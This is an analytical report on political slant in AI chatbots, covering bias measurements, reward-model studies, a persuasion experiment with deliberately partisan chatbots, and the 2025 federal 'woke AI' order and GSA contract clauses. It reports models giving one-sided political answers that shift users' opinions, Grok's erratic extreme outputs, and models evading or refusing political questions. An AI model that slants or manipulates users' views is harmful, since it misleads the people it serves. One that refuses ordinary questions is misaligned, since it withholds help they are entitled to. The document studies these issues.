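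A month later Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a test that gives a model the same task from opposing sides, such as arguing for and then against the Affordable Care Act. A model scores well if it helps both sides equally. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Claude did the grading, and Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

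In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall objects to companies grading their own models for political bias. He adds that his team found chatbots often judged slant differently from people. Anthropic published its prompts, however, so outsiders could rerun its test.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did the same with newer models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a Center for AI Safety paper. They also had models choose repeatedly between two American policy proposals, and used the choices to place each model on a scale with American politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions in 2026 and counted how often they gave only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

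| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post, via The Decoder) | Even-handedness (Phan and colleagues) | Place on the policy scale (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% | not given |
| Claude Opus | 43% (version 4.8) | 90% (version 4.7) | −5.0 (version 4.7) |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | left out because it refused too often |

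GPT-5.5's scores of 80 and 90 per cent don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A chatbot can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, and still argue only for abolition when a user asks what the country should do. Heritage complains about both kinds of behaviour, so a company that reports only even-handedness addresses half of the complaint.

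The policy scale has the same problem as the quizzes, because the models had to pick A or B and write nothing else. Phan and colleagues also placed the politicians on it by having another AI model guess their preferences, so the distance between GPT-5.5 and Biden is approximate.

Newer models aren't reliably more balanced than older ones. Phan and colleagues also tested older and newer models on 50 pairs of matched topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and measured how similar the tone and framing were across each pair. On their scale, where 100 per cent would mean no detectable difference, GPT-4 scored 28 per cent, GPT-5 43 and GPT-5.5 38. Claude's score fell from 49 per cent for Claude 3 Opus to 39 for Opus 4.7, and Grok's fell from 47 for version 4.1 Fast to 25 for 4.3. These scores don't show the direction of the slant. Gemini 3.1 Pro is arguably the most balanced model, since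 it presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers to the Washington Post, two years after Gemini's images had made it the standard example of "woke AI".

### Whether developers intend it

Stepman wrote that the bias belonged to the people controlling the AI. One way to test this is to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Rozado found that base models, which have only been pretrained, scored near the centre on the quizzes and slightly left on his other three methods. The conversational models built from such base models leaned further left. Base models often answer incoherently, which makes their politics hard to measure, but the comparison suggests that pretraining text produces a mild left tilt and fine-tuning adds much of the rest.

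That partly supports Heritage's argument, because developers control fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that they want the result. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, examined reward models, which learn from human ratings how to score a chatbot's answers. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. The researchers gave three publicly available reward models 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, and all three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. These models had been trained on general ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so raters can push a model to the left without being asked to judge its politics.

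In its brief, the America First Policy Institute accepts that a model can be slanted without anyone programming it to be. It says the slant can come from Wikipedia and other training text, and from the contractors who rate answers, who include foreign workers and college students. It also claims there is evidence that executives deliberately bias their models. In April 2025, the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI steer ChatGPT towards "better policies", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". Altman's reply reads like a joke, and even a serious reply on social media wouldn't be evidence of what OpenAI did to the model.

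The politics of Silicon Valley can't be the whole explanation either. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments more often than Claude did. Its developers had no obvious wish to promote American progressivism, though the model may have picked up the slant from English-language text or from the output of American chatbots.

Even so, developers can steer a model's politics. Rozado's comparison included LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two experimental models fine-tuned on partisan text, and each leaned strongly in the intended direction. Instructions alone can have a similar effect. For a persuasion experiment, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, turned GPT-3.5 into a liberal or a conservative chatbot by adding text before each user's message. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76 per cent of the Political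 Compass questions, while the conservative version declined on 6 per cent and the liberal one on none.

Grok is the best commercial example. Musk has promised to make it politically neutral, but Hall writes that he has also "pushed through hasty changes", which led to the "MechaHitler" episode and other extreme views. Yet when Hall's team repeated its survey on models released by late summer 2025, Americans judged Grok the most left-leaning. In the Washington Post's test the following year, Grok 4.3 still argued only the left-leaning side more often than only the right-leaning side. On transgender rights, however, it argued only the right-leaning side, which is Musk's position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that subject. xAI evidently can push its model to the right, but its changes have produced erratic behaviour and haven't removed the underlying slant. Gab,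 a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on "Christian values", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

The 2025 paper *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that the slant follows from alignment itself, the training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. This would explain why models from companies with such different owners have a similar slant. But "inevitability" is too strong, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a mainstream, heavily aligned chatbot, gave both sides almost every time.

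On this evidence, Heritage's writers are right that developers' training produces much of the slant, but they haven't shown that developers intended it. Lack of intent becomes a weaker defence over time, though, because a company that has measured the slant in its product and knows how to reduce it is making a choice if it leaves the slant in place.

### Slant and accuracy

Cochrane and Dorsey argued that political adjustments make AI less truthful, which implies that removing the slant should make it more accurate. Fulay and colleagues tested something close to the reverse by training new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of facts, including science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia, and removed the few political items they found. Across three model sizes and four collections, the reward models still preferred left-leaning statements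 in 11 of 12 combinations.

Training a model to be truthful could plausibly make it lean left on climate change, where right-leaning statements more often conflict with the science. But the models trained on facts leaned left much more on labour unions than on climate change, and science can't settle how much power unions should have. On the death penalty and taxes, the models leaned right.

The models may instead have learned something other than truth. For example, false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more negatives. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a much simpler model that could detect only short runs of words. It showed a similar slant on one of the four collections, a set of basic facts written by AI, but not on the other three. They did not determine the cause. Their experiment also covered only reward models, the largest of which was small by current standards,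 and used political statements written by another AI.

The result does undermine the assumption that a truthful model will automatically be neutral, but it doesn't show that a neutral model would be less truthful. Phan and colleagues came closer to testing that when they retrained a small Chinese model, Qwen3-14B, to treat matched left and right topics alike. Its even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 per cent, its position on the policy scale moved from −8.1 to −5.0, and it became more helpful on political requests. So reducing a chatbot's slant need not make it evasive. But being more helpful doesn't make it more accurate, because it can also help someone argue for something false.

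Phan and colleagues' method also shows where the two goals could conflict. For half of the training prompts, they rewarded answers midway between a left-slanted and a right-slanted version. That works well for gun control, where people disagree about values as well as facts. But if one version is wrong about the facts, the midpoint will be partly wrong too. They say the method is meant to leave points of consensus alone, and acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position.

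Telling models to be neutral is a simpler remedy, but some of the apparent neutrality comes from saying less. In the Stanford study, this instruction made models' answers seem less slanted, and users trusted them more. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance". When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's own instruction to be even-handed, its score for balanced framing rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but its score for helpfulness fell from 64 to 52.

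Rozado recommends that AI models put factual accuracy first and stay neutral on most lawful questions of value. By that standard, Heritage's claim about truthfulness applies to the images of popes but not to a one-sided answer on the death penalty, which can be unfair even if it contains no errors.

### Whether slant changes users' minds

Hall and his colleagues estimate that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. The slant would matter much less if those conversations didn't affect people's opinions.

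Fisher and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them that it might be biased. Participants gave their opinions on two little-known policies, one that conservatives tend to support and one that liberals do. They then discussed each policy with the chatbot and gave their opinions again.

On the conservative policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, people moved towards the chatbot's side even when it was not their own. For Democrats, talking to the conservative chatbot instead of the neutral one multiplied the odds of a larger shift to the right by about 2.7. For Republicans, the liberal chatbot cut those odds by more than half. On the liberal policies, the conservative chatbot again moved both parties to the right, but the liberal one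 had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot had itself moved people to the left, which may explain why.

In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Only 54 per cent of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and those who did were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

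These are large effects for conversations that averaged five exchanges. But the researchers instructed the chatbots to take a side, chose obscure policies on which few people had firm views, and measured opinions immediately afterwards. The experiment shows what a partisan chatbot could do, and ordinary chatbots are usually less one-sided. Burtell told Fox News that "AI is persuasive, and it also leans left", but he was combining results from different kinds of model.

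Phan and colleagues cite a study of 935 voters by Yujin Potter and others that is more directly about elections. After brief conversations with LLMs, about 20 per cent of Trump's supporters reported supporting him less, though that doesn't necessarily mean they would change their vote.

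## The 2025 executive order and the dispute over neutral AI

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The White House released the order alongside its AI Action Plan, a much broader strategy for innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy.

The order's main example is Gemini, although Trump did not name it. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. A press release from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office gives the same three examples. It describes a letter that she, Mike Lee and JD Vance sent to Google in June 2024, asking how the company had developed Gemini and what it was doing to prevent political bias. Vance became vice president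 seven months later, so the letter may be how the Gemini images came to influence federal policy. The shared examples don't prove this, because they had been circulating on X since February 2024.

### What the order requires

The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to put objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history first, and to make clear when the evidence on a question is patchy or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

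That exception is wide, so a user who asks for a speech defending affirmative action can have one. The order also requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to let companies meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A developer could therefore keep a political instruction in its system prompt if it disclosed the instruction to customers.

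Because of the word "intentionally," a developer could argue that it didn't violate the order if a slant came from pretraining text or from raters. But the requirement that models be neutral tools doesn't mention intent, so an agency could still object.

The order's description of DEI covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often a model depicts each race or sex, discriminating by race or sex, and incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppressing facts plainly makes a model less accurate, but incorporating a concept need not, since a model can use a concept accurately. The order names no conservative doctrine as a dogma, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* lists the order with Trump's other measures to end DEI programmes.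 Still, the order's ban on partisan judgments would also cover a conservative slant.

The order works only through government procurement, and its opening section states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market. Agencies may decide whether to apply the principles to models they build themselves and to AI other than LLMs, so an image generator like the one that started the controversy is not automatically covered. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems. If a company breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

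### From the order to federal contracts

OMB director Vought issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. He told agencies to request four things from LLM vendors: an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Only the technical summary might reveal a political slant, and only if the developer had tested for one and included the result.

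Agencies can also choose to ask for system prompts, details of filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use matched political prompts. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vought left the words "such as DEI" out of his version of the neutrality principle. His guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

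The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then wrote a contract clause and revised it twice. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, required "commercial efforts" to follow both principles and named DEI as a dogma. It would also have let the government test models against benchmarks it did not have to disclose. Unlike the order, the draft had no exception for judgments that users prompt or can see.

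Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, write in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that in June GSA dropped the mention of DEI but also the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have to "ensure" compliance. A coalition of contractors replied that companies running someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reported for FedScoop in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. This objection is strong because even xAI, which controls Grok's training, has not removed Grok's slant, and a reseller has far less control.

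GSA largely backed down in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots as well as office software in which an LLM is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, but it no longer bans encoding partisan judgments, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA kept most of the truth-seeking principle but little of the neutrality principle. It also capped a contractor's liability for removing a model at 25 per cent of the value of the affected order.

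The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the final version with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought officials could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, but less easily than before. The order itself is unchanged, so agencies must still buy only models that follow both principles.

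Will's reports on the clause do not name any supplier that has lost work under the order. The government has also kept buying from companies whose models lean left, including OpenAI. In September 2026, GSA agreed to a 27-month deal for discounted access to ChatGPT, according to *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026).

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over how it could use the company's AI, not over enforcement of the order. According to Swanson and Richards's June 2026 Heritage paper, Anthropic's contract ruled out using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon could have stopped working with Anthropic, they write, but it "went further" and treated the company as a hostile supply chain risk. The case went to court. The White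 House soon asked to make Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, available to all federal agencies anyway.

Swanson and Richards present this as a contract dispute and don't link it to "woke AI". But the dispute may have affected GSA's clause. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the March draft followed the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic. That draft required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing work because of company policy. GSA had removed both requirements by June.

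### What links Heritage to the order

Cochrane and Dorsey called for AI free of ideological bias in their March 2025 commentary, four months before Trump signed the order. On the day he signed it, the Heritage Foundation published a statement by Wesley Hodges praising the Action Plan, including its position on ideological bias. Hodges did not mention the order. Heritage's earlier call for this kind of policy and its praise for the accompanying plan do not show that it helped write the order.

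The most direct account of the drafting is an article in City Journal, which the Manhattan Institute publishes. It describes how David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, contacted its author several weeks before the signing for help with defining "woke AI" and with principles that would keep the government from buying it. This is one participant's account of his or her own influence, but it is specific and does not mention Heritage.

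The administration also held a public consultation on the Action Plan in early 2025. It received 10,068 responses, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a page from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. With that many responses, even a close match between one of them and the order would be weak evidence of who shaped the order.

### Whether officials should define neutrality

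The case for the order starts with the fact that the government is a customer. Agencies decide what they need from the cars and software they buy, and they have good reason not to want a chatbot that argues politics with the public. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that strongly opposes the order, accepts that the First Amendment lets the government choose to buy only services that reflect its own views.

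The City Journal article argues that the government is such an important customer that its requirements will shape the whole industry. That will appeal to people who think chatbots mislead the public, but it undermines the comparison between the government and an ordinary customer. EFF's main objection is that the government is not allowed to use its purchasing power to influence what information the public can get. Both sides expect the order to affect ordinary users but disagree about whether it should.

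EFF also argues that the order will make AI less accurate, because developers will stop trying to reduce racial and gender bias. It cites an image generator whose pictures of judges showed men over 90 per cent of the time, although 34 per cent of American judges are women. Correcting those pictures would make them more accurate, but it would mean changing how often the model depicts each sex, which the order's description of DEI seems to condemn. The Gemini images show that such changes can also make a model less accurate. Whether a correction helps depends on the facts of the subject, and a general rule against "manipulation" of representation does not account for this.

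*How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains how pressure on federal suppliers could also affect the AI that the public uses. A company afraid of losing contracts might block questions about climate change or instruct its model to deny the effects of warming. A student using the public version would then probably get much the same answers as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency. The Brennan Center thinks that threatening a company's contracts over an offensive answer could violate the First Amendment, but that the company might give in to avoid a long lawsuit.

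The 2026 tests show little sign of this, since most of the major chatbots still leaned left. That should somewhat reassure the Brennan Center and disappoint anyone who hoped the order would quickly change the industry. The danger of pressure remains, because the government can suspend a model at any time.

Free-market critics share some of the right's complaints about chatbots but don't want the government to address them. Before the order, the Cato Institute warned in a comment on the Action Plan that fighting ideological bias in AI could stifle experimentation, and advised the administration to oppose bias imposed by governments instead. R Street, another free-market think tank, doubts that the order violates the First Amendment, since it doesn't directly regulate how companies build models. It objects that "bias" has no formal definition, so each administration can choose its own.

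Recent history supports R Street's view. In February 2023 Biden told agencies to use AI in a way that advanced equity, and less than two and a half years later Trump told them to avoid AI that favoured DEI. A company that adapts its model to one president's definition may have to undo the work for the next. R Street is more worried about state laws such as Colorado's 2024 algorithmic discrimination act, because they bind private developers whether or not they sell to the government.

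Disclosure would avoid much of this argument. If developers published their instructions and test results, buyers could judge the models for themselves and no official would have to define neutrality. The order already allows this approach, and the three senators had asked Google for similar transparency. But a published system prompt shows only what the developer told the model to do, not any slant that came from pretraining or raters. Test results would show that slant, though they are among the documents Vought made optional.

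### Systemic racism under the two principles

Suppose an employee at a federal housing agency asks a chatbot whether systemic racism exists in American mortgage lending. Truth-seeking requires an accurate answer, and a good one would separate two meanings of "systemic racism". If it means that laws and institutions have disadvantaged black Americans, there are clear historical examples, including federal housing programmes that favoured white neighbourhoods for decades. If it means that today's institutions cause most of the remaining gap in lending, the answer is much less certain, and the chatbot should explain why people disagree.

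The neutrality principle makes that answer risky. The order lists systemic racism among the concepts whose "incorporation" counts as DEI, and it calls DEI a dogma. An official who took the list literally could object to the historical part of the answer, even though it is accurate. If the chatbot denied that systemic racism had ever existed, it would also be making an ideological judgment, and the denial would be false. Refusing to answer would favour neither side but would leave a partly factual question unanswered.

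The exception for prompted judgments helps here because the employee raised the subject. It would help less if she had asked only why lenders reject black applicants more often than white ones. The chatbot would have to decide whether to bring up discrimination, and either decision could look partisan. The exception for visible judgments, by contrast, is too broad, because a developer could publish an instruction to treat systemic racism as a fact, or as a myth, and argue that it had complied.

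The order can also be read less strictly, as forbidding only answers that distort the facts to suit DEI. Accurate history would then be allowed, and the two principles would seldom conflict. This reading is reasonable, but a company can't be sure that the officials in charge of its contract will share it.

### A neutral standard or a choice of models

Some researchers accept that full neutrality is out of reach. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) became the basis of a Stanford policy brief. Its authors include Jillian Fisher, who led the persuasion experiment with biased chatbots, and Ruth Appel of Stanford. The paper proposes techniques at three levels. In a single answer, a model can present several reasonable views, decline to take a side or disclose its own slant. Across a whole system, a developer can apply consistent rules and explain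 them. Across the market, users can choose among models with different leanings. Each technique has a drawback; refusing to answer, for instance, is safe but unhelpful.

Setting out several reasonable views would work well for the causes of today's gap in mortgage lending, but badly for the history, where a second view could simply be wrong.

Heritage's writers have supported different remedies. Cochrane and Dorsey demand that every model meet a standard for being unbiased, while Swanson and Richards support competition among AIs that can each have a slant. A standard makes more sense inside government, because competition doesn't protect people who can't choose their chatbot. A federal employee has to use the one their agency bought, and someone asking a benefits office's chatbot for help can't switch to a rival. Competition makes more sense for everyone else, because they can choose a chatbot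 without first agreeing on what neutrality means.

The two remedies are compatible as long as the federal standard affects only federal purchases. If it shapes the whole industry, as hoped in the City Journal article, developers may all move towards one administration's idea of neutrality, and users would lose some of the variety that Swanson and Richards want.

### Vance's speech and the New Republic's reply

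Vance returned to the subject on 1 December 2026 at Samford University in Alabama, a month after his party's midterm election losses, which PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) called a "historic defeat". He said the people behind almost every powerful model, with the "possible exception of Elon Musk", are extremely secular and extremely progressive. He warned that "without accountability to the American people" they would embed their worldview in every answer, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026).

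The complaint about religion goes beyond the order, which concentrates on race and sex. The main studies of slant measured politics, not secularism. Vance gave the example of a homeowner's security system, which he said Claude had rewritten so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. One incident can't establish a general practice, and what this one shows depends on what the homeowner had asked Claude to do. "Accountability" is also vaguer than anything in the order. It could mean disclosure or stricter purchasing rules, but it could also mean regulating private chatbots, which the order says the government should hesitate to do.

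Four days later, Molloy (2026) replied in The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, with *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, mocking Vance for exempting "the one guy who's been caught doing it". The criticism is fair, since Musk's changes to Grok are the best-documented case of a major developer pushing its chatbot's politics in a chosen direction. But researchers have also measured a slant in other companies' models, so "con" is too strong a word for the claim that most chatbots lean left. The word is easier to defend as a description of Vance's claim that everyone except Musk is biasing their chatbots on purpose.
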